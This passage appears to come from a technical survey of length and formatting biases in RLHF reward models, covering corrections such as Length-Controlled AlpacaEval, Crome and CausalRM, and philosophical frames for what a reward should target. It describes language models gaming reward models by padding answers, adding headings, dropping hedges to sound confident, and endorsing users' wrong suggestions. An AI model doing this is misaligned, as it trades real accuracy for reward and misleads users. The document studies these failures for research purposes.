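| WebGPT | 0.72 → −0.13 | 61.5% → 52.6% |
| Technical forum | 0.55 → −0.09 | 70% → 61.9% |
| Automatically labelled dialogues | 0.67 → 0.62 | 80% → 73.1% |

In the dialogues, the correlation barely weakened even though the labels no longer favoured length overall. In WebGPT it disappeared, but the model then did little better than guessing. This suggests that it had learned little apart from length, though balancing also left it with less data. Singhal and colleagues found that the models' predictions were uncertain for most training pairs. The confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer.

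Balancing removes the overall link between length and winning, whatever its cause, so it can't separate raters' influence from excess. In world A, a model that judged accuracy perfectly would learn from balancing to penalise length, with a length bonus of −1.05.

A different change to the data gives better evidence that a reward model can rely on length more than is necessary to predict the labels. Singhal and colleagues added pairs in which an answer to the right question was preferred to an answer to a different question. On WebGPT, this cut the reward's correlation with length from 0.72 to 0.35, while accuracy rose slightly to 62.5%.

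Zhang and colleagues tested how few pairs can create a bias. They removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a version of UltraFeedback, then added pairs in which the formatted version of an answer always beat the plain one. When the added pairs made up 0.7% of the data (at most about 500 pairs), the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. In a separate test, the same share of pairs with bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

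The added labels favoured formatting every time, and the reward model favoured it less often than that, so the result does not show a model amplifying the bias in its labels. A small addition had a large effect because the rest of the data contained no examples of the feature. A few raters with a consistent taste could therefore determine how a reward model treats a rare feature, even if most other people would disagree. Before any additions, the reward model favoured bold in 57.5% of the 200 test pairs, although none of the training pairs contained bold. With that many test pairs, this could be chance. If it is not, it must have come from something other than those raters' responses to bold.

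A reward model's bias also depends on how much weight training gives each pair. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) kept the Skywork labels but reweighted the pairs according to their effect on benchmark results. The reward model's accuracy rose by 14.2 points on tests where style favoured the wrong answer, with no loss of accuracy on the benchmark overall. Some of the original bias therefore came from how training used the labels. But the benchmark measures correctness, so the improvement does not show that the new model reproduces raters' choices better.

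### Recent reward models

Style biases persist in recent reward models, though not always in the familiar direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and one older one on school mathematics. Each question had a wrong answer and a correct one, both averaging under 200 words, and a verbose version of the correct answer averaging 477 words. A model that ignored verbosity would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was short or verbose.

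All five models failed this test. The older one favoured verbose answers, but several of the newer ones penalised verbosity, sometimes enough to score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this may have caused the reversal.

The correlation between a reward model's scores and answer length can also be misleading in recent models. Fein and colleagues describe Skywork-Llama-8B as one of the models that overcorrected for length, yet its scores on a broad benchmark still correlated positively with length, at about 0.27. The longer answers in the benchmark may have been better, whereas the extra words in the mathematics test did not make answers more correct.

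Other biases persisted. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models endorsed it in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they got right without the suggestion.

These are errors if the target is correctness, but Fein and colleagues did not ask raters to judge the same answers, so the results do not measure how far the models' bias exceeds the raters'. Raters may dislike a 477-word solution to a simple sum, just as most raters in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues rejected the lengthened answers. They may also rate hedged answers lower, as the models do, since confident wording makes people more likely to believe an answer.

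### Which part is an error

The excess may be useful to someone who wants to reproduce raters' choices, because the length bonus improves a model's predictions of those choices on ordinary pairs. In world A, a model that can identify the more accurate answer in 80% of pairs has an average log loss of 0.57 without length and 0.51 with it.

The improvement lasts only while longer answers remain more accurate, and a language model trained on these rewards can raise its score by adding words without adding accuracy. Raters in world A would not prefer the padded answers, so the reward model's predictions would become wrong. The excess is therefore an error even for a developer who only wants to satisfy these raters. Something similar can happen with formatting. When Zhang and colleagues trained language models against their reward models, the share of answers with bold text and lists rose, and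 it rose more when training kept generating new answers for the reward model to score.

That argument does not apply to the part of the bias that matches raters' own choices. In world B, a language model trained with a length bonus of 1.53 will also produce longer answers, but the raters will choose them. This part of the bias is an error only if the target is something other than the raters' choices.

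## What corrections for style assume and what they do

Votes alone don't show how much of a reward model's length bonus matches raters' own preferences, so anyone who removes the bonus has to make an assumption about how style affects labels. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), an early correction for reward models, draws length as a confounding factor that misleads the model and lists raters' biases as a separate influence on the labels. This diagram fits world A, where raters ignore length. Several later corrections include an arrow from length to preference, so their authors have to explain why a reward model should ignore that influence.

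### Length as a mediator

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark for chatbots. The model under test and a baseline model answer the same 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the tested model's win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the two models' answers were equally long. They fitted this regression to the judge's preferences:

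log-odds that the tested model wins = θ + φ × tanh(d/s) + ψ × γ

Here θ is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline, d is how much longer its answer is, and s is the standard deviation of d. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so each extra word matters less than the one before. The weight φ measures how much length helps this model. The last term accounts for how easy or hard each instruction is for the baseline. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities. A model compared with itself still scores 50%.

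They describe length as one of several "undesirable mediators". The choice of model affects the length of the answer, which affects the judge, and the regression is meant to isolate the model's direct effect. Calling length a mediator claims that it causally affects preference, and calling it undesirable is a value judgment that has to come from outside the regression. As with style control in arenas, the estimate is reliable only if content doesn't affect both length and preference.

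The original AlpacaEval did not correct for length because its developers had found that people had biases similar to the judge's. Once it became a public leaderboard, model developers could exploit the judge's bias in ways that, according to Dubois and colleagues, would probably not have worked on people. Their objection is therefore partly that the judge's bias goes beyond that of human raters.

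To test the correction, they asked models to answer as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates in per cent before and after length control.

| Model | Concise prompt | Standard prompt | Detailed prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo (also the baseline) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
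| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

The spread, which they measured as the normalised standard deviation across the three prompts, fell from 25% to 10%. But the range for Claude 2.1 shrank only from 15 points to 12, and the range for GPT-3.5 grew slightly. Even a perfect correction might leave a range, because a request for detail changes content as well as length. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4 as a judge prefers detailed answers but does not prefer repetition, so some of the remaining range may come from the judge rewarding added information.

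Length control also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The arena rankings still reflected any preference voters had for length. The increase therefore suggests that the automatic judge favoured length more than voters did, but it doesn't show that removing the whole length term was right.

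Dubois and colleagues had to guard against developers cutting short the answers that a model was doing badly on. The model's worst losses would then coincide with short answers, and the regression would attribute the losses to length and cancel them. A weak penalty on φ makes the regression attribute losses to the model first. The same ambiguity arises without manipulation when a model gives short answers where its knowledge is limited.

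### Drawing the arrow and removing it

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe spurious correlations as associations that don't reflect true causal relationships, and count length bias among them. Yet they explain length bias by saying that annotators may unconsciously associate longer answers with better ones, and their causal graph has a direct arrow from length to the label, which means that length genuinely influences the label. The two descriptions are consistent only if "causal" means causing the true reward, which the graph keeps separate from the label. In a footnote, they say "true" refers to what the user believes to be true, so the user chooses the target.

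They also say that more data can't remove spurious correlations. This is true in world B, but in world A it is true only while the model lacks a good measure of accuracy.

Their correction aims at counterfactual invariance, meaning that a score stays the same when only length changes. They consider it very hard to rewrite an answer at another length with all else equal, so they target a statistical consequence of this invariance instead. They sort answers into bins by length and penalize differences in the distribution of scores between bins. The unconditional version compares all answers across bins, while the conditional version compares winning and losing answers separately.

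The invented worlds show when each version is appropriate. Suppose a reward model already scores answers by accuracy alone. A good correction would then leave it unchanged. The table gives the share of answers that are more accurate than the other answer in their pair.

| | World A: longer | World A: shorter | World B: longer | World B: shorter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All answers | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
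| Winning answers | 97% | 69% | 64% | 90% |
| Losing answers | 31% | 3% | 10% | 36% |

The unconditional penalty does not affect this model in world B, where longer and shorter answers are equally accurate. In world A it pushes the model away from accuracy. The conditional penalty does harm in both worlds. In world B, short answers are more accurate than long ones among both winners and losers, so the model can reduce the penalty by giving longer answers a bonus.

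Wang and colleagues trained language models against reward models with length penalties of different strengths. Both versions gave a better trade-off between length and win rate than an ordinary reward model with a simple length penalty. Reward models with stronger penalties ranked shorter answers higher, so the penalty works on the model. But no raters compared the same content at two lengths, so we can't tell whether the length bonus it removed was excess or a preference that raters shared.

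### Letting a language model decide what counts

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) present Crome, a method that divides an answer's features into causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. They remove the arrow by assuming that the true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes. They also assume that this dependence would stay the same with different raters or answer-writing models, while correlations with spurious attributes might change. Length in world B fits neither category well, because its effect would persist if the answer-writing models changed but might not if the raters did.

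A language model names the causal attributes, and Crome then adds two kinds of training pair:

- **Causal pairs.** A language model rewrites an answer to make one causal attribute better or worse, for example by making it less factual, and tries to change little else. The version with the better attribute counts as the winner.
- **Neutral pairs.** Two existing answers go with a new, unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the pair counts as a tie, and training pushes the two scores together.

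No rater votes on these pairs. The value judgment lies in the list of attributes. Headings that make an answer clearer can earn credit through the causal pairs if the language model's list includes clarity, but not if it includes only factuality and relevance.

Adding ties also involves a judgment, as a calculation can illustrate. Suppose a reward model adds a length bonus to an accuracy bonus and can tell which answer is more accurate in 80% of pairs. For every original pair, it also trains on one tied pair with a longer and a shorter answer. If it applies the same length bonus to unrelated questions, the ties reduce that bonus from 0.88 to 0.36 in world A and from 1.17 to 0.51 in world B. The ties remove nearly the same proportion in both worlds, but everything they remove in world A is error, while in world B they make the model understate a real preference for length among the raters.

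A more flexible model could learn to ignore headings under an unrelated question and still reward them under the right one. That would make sense if raters like headings because headings help them find relevant material. But it also means neutral pairs can't guarantee that a model ignores style.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried labelling an answer and its paraphrase as a tie, and warn that paraphrasing can accidentally change content. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) generate pairs with similar content but different lengths, and pairs with similar lengths but different content. Raters' votes on the first kind of pair would show whether length sways them. Kim and colleagues assume that a reward model should judge content independently of verbosity, and use the pairs to train one to do so.

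With Google's Gemma-2-9B as the underlying model, Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 81.2% to 87.8%. Most of the gain came from safety (77.5% to 87.1%), reasoning (85.9% to 94.4%) and a set of difficult chat questions. Accuracy on ordinary chat hardly changed. Crome also outperformed a rival method on 21 of 23 tests that altered the text without changing its meaning. These results support the method if the target is correctness or safety. They can't show that raters are wrong to like structure, and the scores in the training data, UltraFeedback, came from a language model rather than human raters.

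Fein and colleagues state their target more openly. They want length to make no difference to the reward when correctness is the same, so that verbosity alone can't lead a model to prefer a wrong answer. They don't seek "global length neutrality". The second half of their aim is weaker than the first, because a model with an accuracy bonus of 2 and a length bonus of 1 would never rank a long wrong answer above a short correct one but would still reward padding.

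### Tests with an inserted phrase

CausalRM, the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, needs no list of attributes. It splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts. Only the first part determines the score, and training limits it to little more than the information needed to predict the labels. An auxiliary model is trained to predict the labels from the second part, and training adjusts the representation to make those predictions fail.

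The paper's abstract describes spurious features as having no causal relation to human labels, but the paper later describes them as having no effect on the true reward. The two descriptions classify length differently in world B. The training procedure uses only labels, and length helps to predict them in world B, so length belongs in the part that determines the score. If CausalRM works as designed, it will therefore keep the length bonus.

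The paper's test for sycophancy can't reveal this. The researchers took conversations that people had already labelled and put "Sure, here is the response:" at the start of 80% of the winning answers and 20% of the losing ones. They trained reward models on the altered data, then tested them on pairs where the phrase was equally common among winners and losers. An ordinary reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained on the original data, while CausalRM lost 1.7 points. On datasets from other sources, the losses were 5.8 and 1.1 points.

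The raters never saw the phrase, so it can't have influenced them. The test creates only a spurious correlation, and a method could pass it without removing any real influence of style on raters. Despite the test's name, the phrase doesn't endorse anyone's opinion.

Even as an example of co-occurrence, this test is unusual, because the label determines where the phrase goes. If the insertions are independent and only one of two answers has the phrase, that answer is the winner 94% of the time, so the phrase is worth a bonus of ln 16, or 2.77 log-odds. Unlike the length bonus in world A, which disappears once the model measures accuracy perfectly, this bonus would remain even with a perfect measure of content. The phrase carries information about how the rater voted, even when the vote was surprising.

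Wang and colleagues had earlier run a similar test with the phrase "Yes, you are right." The user in each prompt had tentatively suggested the correct answer, so agreement was appropriate. The researchers then trained language models against each reward model and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts, compared with 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

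The conditional penalty may have done best because of how they built the data. Among both winning and losing answers, the phrase appears at random, so it is unrelated to content within each group. The conditional penalty would therefore not change a model that judges only content. In world B, where length affects the vote, it is the unconditional penalty that would leave such a model unchanged. A developer who chose between the two penalties by their results on this data would pick the wrong one for a feature that sways raters.

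A developer could test whether the phrase influences raters by inserting it into some answers before the raters vote. If raters then favoured the answers with the phrase, a reward model that ignored it would predict their choices less accurately, and the developer would have to decide whether that loss of accuracy was a fault.

### Questions that call for longer answers

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, keep the arrow and let its strength vary. They argue that someone who asks for a simple explanation of a topic may want a long answer, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a short one. Their reward model gives each answer a quality score and a length score, and a third component reads the prompt and decides how much the length score should count:

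reward = quality score + weight(prompt) × length score

They compared this adaptive model with an ordinary one and with two uniform corrections. One balances the data so that long and short answers win equally often. The other, called ODIN, also learns separate quality and length scores but discards the length score. They trained all four on WebGPT's human comparisons.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors where the longer answer had won | Errors where the shorter answer had won |
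| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Bu and colleagues conclude that uniform correction hurts on "length-sensitive" questions, where people want longer answers. But their appendix defines a pair as length-sensitive if the longer answer won. Any model that relies less on length will tend to make more errors on those pairs, regardless of what the questions are about or what the raters wanted.

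The fall in overall accuracy doesn't have this problem, but it could occur in world A too. Suppose a model there can identify the more accurate answer in only 70% of pairs. If it ignores length, it agrees with 66% of votes, but if it always picks the longer answer, it agrees with 74%. So a model that ignores length can lose accuracy on familiar data even when raters don't care about length.

The language models that Bu and colleagues trained with each reward model provide better evidence, because they wrote new answers. On length-sensitive questions, GPT-4o preferred the answers of the ODIN-trained model 26% of the time and those of the model trained with the ordinary reward 40% of the time, and the rest were ties. On the other questions, ODIN won 30% to 22%. The adaptive model beat the ordinary one by 40% to 30% on length-sensitive questions and 34% to 26% on the others. Even if GPT-4o favours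 length in general, that alone wouldn't explain why ODIN lost on one group of questions and won on the other. So some questions probably do benefit more from long answers, although the judge was a language model and the benefit may come from the extra content.

Sometimes people state the length they want, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* points out. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use such requests to separate length from quality in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*. They argue that it isn't always reasonable to force this separation, because an answer that ignores a requested length is worse.

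An ordinary training pair has one prompt and two answers. They add pairs with one answer and two prompts, and train the model to predict which prompt the answer fits better:

P(prompt 1 fits better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(prompt 1, answer) − r(prompt 2, answer))))

For example, a 120-word answer fits a question with no length request better than it fits the same question with a 50-word limit, and it fits a version that asks for at least 100 words better still. The researchers can create these pairs automatically by adding length requests to existing prompts.

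The same answer appears on both sides of each new pair, so any part of the reward that depends only on the answer cancels out, including a general length bonus. The new pairs teach the model when length matters, but they can reduce that bonus only indirectly, as the model learns to connect length with what the user asked for.

Cai and colleagues also show that ordinary reward models may use the prompt very little. Six models trained on human labels picked the winning answer in 56% to 64% of test pairs. When the researchers replaced each prompt with the words "empty prompt", the models picked the winner in 58% to 65% of pairs, and with random prompts in 56% to 64%. The models mostly preferred the same answers as before. Always choosing the longer answer would have done about as well, since it won about 60% of these pairs. The models may also have relied on other qualities that are visible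 without the prompt, such as fluency, but their scores did rise strongly with length.

For a fairer test, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each pair twice, keeping the meaning similar but making the winning answer shorter in one version and longer in the other. They labeled the original winner as the winner in both versions. This assumes that raters would still choose the same answer after the lengths changed, as they would in world A. In world B, making the less accurate answer longer would give it a 53% chance of winning, and the test would count a model that predicted this as wrong. The researchers' own method did best among the reward models they compared. Cai and colleagues also report that language models trained with a version of it wrote shorter, higher-quality answers than models trained with the alternatives.

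### What a length penalty did in training

A correction that works on a reward model can still have side effects when a language model trains on the corrected reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment with a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and a recent Skywork reward model. The researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer and repeated each setting four times.

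| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | about the same | about the same |

Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes. The researchers' explanation is that hedging adds words and reward models already score confident answers higher, so under a penalty on length the language model could raise its reward by dropping its hedges. They call this bias substitution, because pressure to exploit one bias moves to another.

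That explains the increase in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. Penalizing every token discourages useful content as well as padding, and a model with less room may answer open questions worse even if its tendency towards confidence doesn't change. The stable multiple-choice score suggests that the model hadn't lost the underlying knowledge. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and it used only one language model and one reward model. It does show that a penalty can shorten answers as intended and still do damage elsewhere.

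### Why a fixed dataset can't certify a correction

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, for example by checking that its scores no longer correlate with length and that it still picks the better answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no test of this kind can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the developer knows the true reward of every answer in the set.

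The reason lies in how training uses the reward. The usual method rewards high scores but also penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point. The best solution under this rule is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

where a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. The reward only makes some of the starting model's possible answers more common and others rarer. Removing a length bonus therefore also changes whatever tends to accompany length in that model's answers, and the test set may contain a different pattern.

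A simple case makes this exact. Suppose the features of the starting model's answers follow a joint normal distribution, and the reward gives length a weight of g. Removing that weight changes the average of any other feature by

−(g/β) × covariance of that feature with length

If g/β is 1, each feature has a standard deviation of 1, and confidence has a correlation of −0.3 with length, average confidence rises by 0.3. With a correlation of zero it stays the same. The same formula applies to the true reward. Depending on the starting model, one correction can thus have four different outcomes:

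| In the starting model's answers, greater length goes with | Effect of removing the length bonus | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower true reward, no change in confidence | True reward rises | Success |
| Lower true reward, less confidence | True reward and confidence rise | Success with a side effect |
| Higher true reward, less confidence | True reward falls, confidence rises | Bias substitution |
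| Higher true reward, no change in confidence | True reward falls | Overcorrection |

The proof constructs four starting models with these outcomes while keeping the reward model, the correction and the test set the same, so every score calculated from the test set is identical in all four cases. A larger or better-labelled test set doesn't help, because the missing information is about the answers the language model will write.

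The researchers found such a link in 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter on average, after controls for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore encourage sycophancy, although it had no significant effect on sycophancy in the training experiment.

They also retested a published correction that estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts the trend. Across five reward models, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 in pooled answers to many prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models then favoured shorter ones, and three of these had a stronger length bias than before the correction. The comparison within prompts matters more because reward models are used to choose between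 answers to the same prompt. With one of the models, using the corrected scores to pick the best of several answers to school mathematics problems lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

A second theorem in *Reward Bias Substitution* gives a sufficient test of whether a correction works. The developer trains one language model on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, then compares their answers on true reward and on every other spurious feature. The impossibility proof doesn't apply to Length-Controlled AlpacaEval, because it judges answers that the tested models write themselves, but it doesn't report what happened to confidence or sycophancy. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported everything the theorem requires. Five showed the true reward falling in at least one setting. Another twelve reported that it rose but didn't track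 the other features.

Both theorems take the true reward as given. Suppose that removing the length bonus of 1.53 in world B makes a language model stop padding its answers and changes nothing else. If the true reward is accuracy, the correction neither raises nor lowers it. If the true reward is what raters prefer, the same correction is an overcorrection that lowers the reward, because raters would choose the padded version about 82% of the time.

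## Which influences a reward model should ignore

Bell and Wang's frames give reasons for rejecting a correlation, but a developer also needs a target for the reward model. The four main candidates are what people actually choose, what they would choose if informed and attentive, how well an answer serves the user's task, and a standard that stays valid once language models are trained against it.

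### What people actually choose

The argument for following people's choices is that presentation is part of what they want. Lambert objects to critics who dismiss preference training as "just style transfer". He points out that retelling familiar material well can produce a bestseller, and that users benefit when a model is more fun to use. On this view, a rater who picks the answer with headings is still judging its quality, because clear presentation is part of that quality.

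The economics paper *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2007) starts from a more general principle, that it is better to give a person what he would choose for himself than what someone else would choose for him. A developer who removes the length bonus in world B violates this principle by giving people what the developer would choose for them.

Lambert's explanation of why answers grow longer shows a weakness in this argument. He writes that longer answers can feel more thorough or even more trustworthy to people who judge them quickly. Someone who picks an answer because it feels trustworthy wants a trustworthy answer and may not have got one. The economists' principle also concerns choices people make for themselves, whereas many preference labels come from annotators judging answers to questions they did not ask.

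A defender can answer the second point by using only users' choices between answers to their own questions. The defender can answer the first by saying that people are entitled to go by impressions, as they do with novels and restaurants, and that anyone who overrules them needs a better standard. That argument is a good defence of a liking for headings but a poor defence of an answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine.

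### What they would choose if informed and attentive

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist Harsanyi distinguishes manifest preferences from true ones. A person's manifest preferences are the ones their behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Their true preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind.

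Harsanyi's later paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment. Medicine A is the best one, and B would be useless. Giving him A overrules his request but follows his wish to recover. Harsanyi bases this on preference autonomy, the principle that the final test of what is good for someone is that person's own preferences.

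Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, offer a more practical version. They define an ancillary condition as a feature of the situation, such as the time of day, that may affect a choice but has no bearing on which option is better for the person. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. The comparison therefore stays open if someone chooses x over y under one ancillary condition and y over x under another.

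They also discard choices in which the person misperceived the options. In their example, someone chooses x after hearing the options described, but chooses y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, the person may have misread the text, so the first choice is the better guide. Mistakes in this sense are errors about what the options are, not about what to want.

Style fits this scheme awkwardly because a single feature can belong to both of its categories. Bernheim and Rangel separate conditions of experience, such as the colour of a car, from conditions of choice, though they accept that analysts will draw the line in different places. Headings are a condition of experience because the user will read the answer with them, but they are also a condition of choice because they are a way of presenting claims and may affect how true the claims seem.

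Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that true preferences exist. They argue that the approach pictures a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In one experiment they discuss, students who were given a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. No missing fact explains the gap, and nothing shows which figure is right. A rater might similarly prefer lists in the morning and prose in the evening without being wrong at either time. Harsanyi himself concedes that nobody can observe informed preferences directly.

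But Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear, as when a household pays more than it needs to for the same energy. A rater who believes a false claim makes a similar mistake, whereas a taste for lists is more like the mug. A developer can correct for the rater's mistake without claiming to know anyone's ideal taste. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the approach more broadly, arguing that it needs no inner rational agent if rationality means coherence among a person's attitudes.

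### How well the answer serves the task

*Utility, Informed Preference, or Happiness* argues that Harsanyi's reasons for moving from actual to informed preferences should have led him further, to happiness as what ultimately matters. A developer need not accept that conclusion to see the appeal of judging an answer by what it does for the person who asked. Someone with a broken program wants it to run, and the style of the answer does not affect whether it does.

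*RLHS* (2025) proposes letting raters see the consequences of an answer before they judge it. In ordinary preference labeling, raters see none of the steps that follow the answer. As they see more of these steps, the difference in usefulness they perceive between two models approaches the true difference exponentially fast. The result for raters' choices assumes that they follow a logistic rule, as in the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the usefulness they have seen. A rater who also likes long answers for their own sake would violate this assumption, and seeing more steps would not remove that preference.

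Many conversations, such as those where a user asks for a joke or talks about a bad day, have no outcome that anyone can check. Someone also has to describe the task, and a narrow description would leave out the enjoyment that Lambert counts as value. An answer can also serve its user at other people's expense. Harsanyi excludes malice and envy from his account of social good even when they are a person's true preferences, and a developer who rewards usefulness needs a similar limit.

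Users often state the task in the prompt, which leaves developers less room to invent one. When the prompt doesn't specify the task and no outcome is available, the developer can rely on people's choices. This approach mixes different standards, but it gives clear answers in medicine and programming, where errors have serious consequences and evidence about outcomes is often available.

### A standard that stays valid under training

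A cue that indicates quality today may stop doing so once a language model trains on the reward and learns to supply it.

Suppose half of all answers are good, and that 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones have headings. These numbers are invented. An answer with headings is then good 80% of the time, perhaps because human writers found it hard to organise material they did not understand. Now suppose training adds headings to some of the plain answers, whatever their quality:

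| Plain answers that gain headings | Good answers with headings | Bad answers with headings | Chance that an answer with headings is good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 98% | 92% | 52% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The cue stops being informative because a bad answer can gain it as easily as a good one. If only good answers could gain it, it would stay informative. Once all the good answers and the original 20% of bad ones had it, 83% of the answers with the cue would be good. Passing a test that the model can neither see nor alter is closer to this kind of cue than headings are.

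*Lecture 9*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, relates such failures to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being good when people make it a target. In Lambert's example, preference training produced large gains on AlpacaEval and similar automatic leaderboards without proportional gains in arenas, which are harder to game. Chattiness, his word for length, emoji and heavy formatting, was a common symptom. But he also praises Starling Beta, a model that rose ten places in the arena while its answers grew longer, because he thinks the extra length helped raters. Longer answers after training therefore don't prove that the reward has failed.

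Durability is not enough by itself. A word counter would keep counting words correctly however hard a language model trained against it, but it doesn't measure quality. In world B even the length bonus would be durable, because raters there would keep choosing padded answers. The fourth target therefore has to be combined with one of the others, which defines what the standard must keep measuring. It still adds a useful test, because it can reject a cue that predicts quality well in today's data but would stop doing so once a model trained against it.

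### Saying which paths are acceptable

After choosing a target, a developer has to work out what it implies for each path by which style affects the label. Machine-learning fairness researchers have a method for a similar problem. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2019) uses the example of a child-abuse hotline whose staff decide which families to visit. Race must not directly affect that decision, but it may be acceptable for staff to act on circumstances that predict abuse, even if those circumstances are associated with race.

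The data alone are not enough to determine which of these paths are acceptable. Nabi and colleagues leave that choice to the people who use the method, with advice from policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists or the public. They build on *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017), which also calls the choice of paths a "domain specific issue". Once someone has chosen, the analyst estimates the effect along the forbidden paths, then finds the probability distribution closest to the real one among those in which that effect is zero or close to it.

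The same steps apply to formatting. Let Y(s, i) be 1 if a rater would choose an answer shown in style s while having impression i of its accuracy, and 0 otherwise. Let I(s) be the impression that style s produces. Write 1 for formatted and 0 for plain, and E for the average over raters. The total effect of formatting is the sum of two parts:

without a changed impression: E[Y(1, I(0))] − E[Y(0, I(0))]

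through the changed impression: E[Y(1, I(1))] − E[Y(1, I(0))]

Suppose formatting raises an answer's win rate against the plain version from 50% to 80%, but would raise it only to 62% if it didn't change how accurate raters thought the answer was. Then 12 of the 30 points come from ease of use or simple liking, and 18 come from perceived accuracy. A developer who objects only to the effect on perceived accuracy should keep a formatting bonus of ln(0.62/0.38), or 0.49 log-odds, out of the full 1.39. Removing the whole bonus would also remove the influence of ease of use and liking, which the developer accepts.

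Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, describe two default positions on causal paths from a sensitive attribute to a decision. From the sceptical viewpoint, every path is suspect unless it passes through a "resolving variable", one whose influence the analyst accepts. In their example, women had a lower overall acceptance rate at Berkeley because they applied to more competitive departments. An analyst who accepts choice of department as a resolving variable will not count that path as discrimination. From the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a variable the analyst has marked as an objectionable proxy.

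The two defaults agree about headings when the developer has marked the path of influence. Both give headings credit for helping a reader find a fact if the developer has marked that help as resolving, and both refuse credit for making a false claim look true if the developer has marked the false impression as a proxy. They disagree when a reader just likes headings and the developer has marked nothing on that path. The sceptic removes this influence, while the benevolent developer keeps it. *Reward models should ignore style* and *raters may like what they like* are both defaults of this kind, and neither follows from the data.

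Counterfactual invariance to formatting forbids every causal path from formatting to the reward. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) notes the equivalent result in fairness, where path-specific fairness becomes ordinary counterfactual fairness if it covers all the paths. A developer who requires full invariance therefore also rules out rewarding headings for being useful.

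The paths may be impossible to measure even after they are marked. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, even with the resolving variables specified, no criterion based only on observed data can determine in general whether a predictor discriminates. Two different causal graphs can produce the same data, as worlds A and B produce the same win counts. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) finds that two earlier sets of experiments on a standard dataset did not meet the conditions needed to guarantee that their path-specific effects could be recovered.

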